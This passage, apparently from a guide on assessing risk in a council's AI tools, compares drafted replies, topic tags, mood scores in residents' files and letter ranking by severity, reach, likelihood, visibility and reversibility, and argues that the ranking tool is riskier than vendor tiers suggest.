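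| | Drafted reply | Topic tag on a letter | Mood score in a resident's file | Ranking that decides whose letter gets read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually a wrong date. At worst, bad advice about an eviction | Usually a delay. At worst, a gas leak filed under "parks" | Often nothing. At worst, police at the door or years of wary treatment | A wait. At worst, an eviction before anyone reads the letter |
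| Reach | Everyone who writes | Everyone who writes | Everyone who writes, even about bins | Everyone who writes |
| Likelihood, per month | 50 wrong letters | 300 misfiled letters | About 500 people wrongly flagged | 50 urgent letters missed |
| Visibility | High, because the resident reads the reply | Low, because the resident sees only silence | Almost none, unless she asks for her file | Low, because the resident sees only silence |
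| Reversibility | Usually good, with a second letter | Usually good, once somebody notices | Poor, once staff have copied the score | Partial. The council can read the letter late but can't give back the time |

The reply and the ranking each go wrong 50 times a month. All 50 ranking errors affect people with urgent problems, while most of the 50 wrong letters contain a mistake like the wrong bin day. Residents can also spot a wrong letter and complain. On these figures the ranking is clearly worse than the reply, although most vendors' rules would put the reply in the higher tier.

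The topic tag's harms are close to the reply's. The tag makes more mistakes, but they are mostly milder and easy to fix once somebody finds them. The mood score is the hardest to rank. If the council deleted each flag once a clerk had read the letter, the mood score's column would look better than the reply's.

The first column looks so good because the clerk catches mistakes. If the council replaced the drafting tool with a chatbot that answered residents directly, all 500 mistakes would go out, some to people who would act on them within the hour. Anyone could also try to make the chatbot produce something abusive or dangerous. For a company that sells an open-ended image or code generator to the public, severity would have to include sexual deepfakes and cyberattacks, and the first column would then have the most severe worst case in the table.
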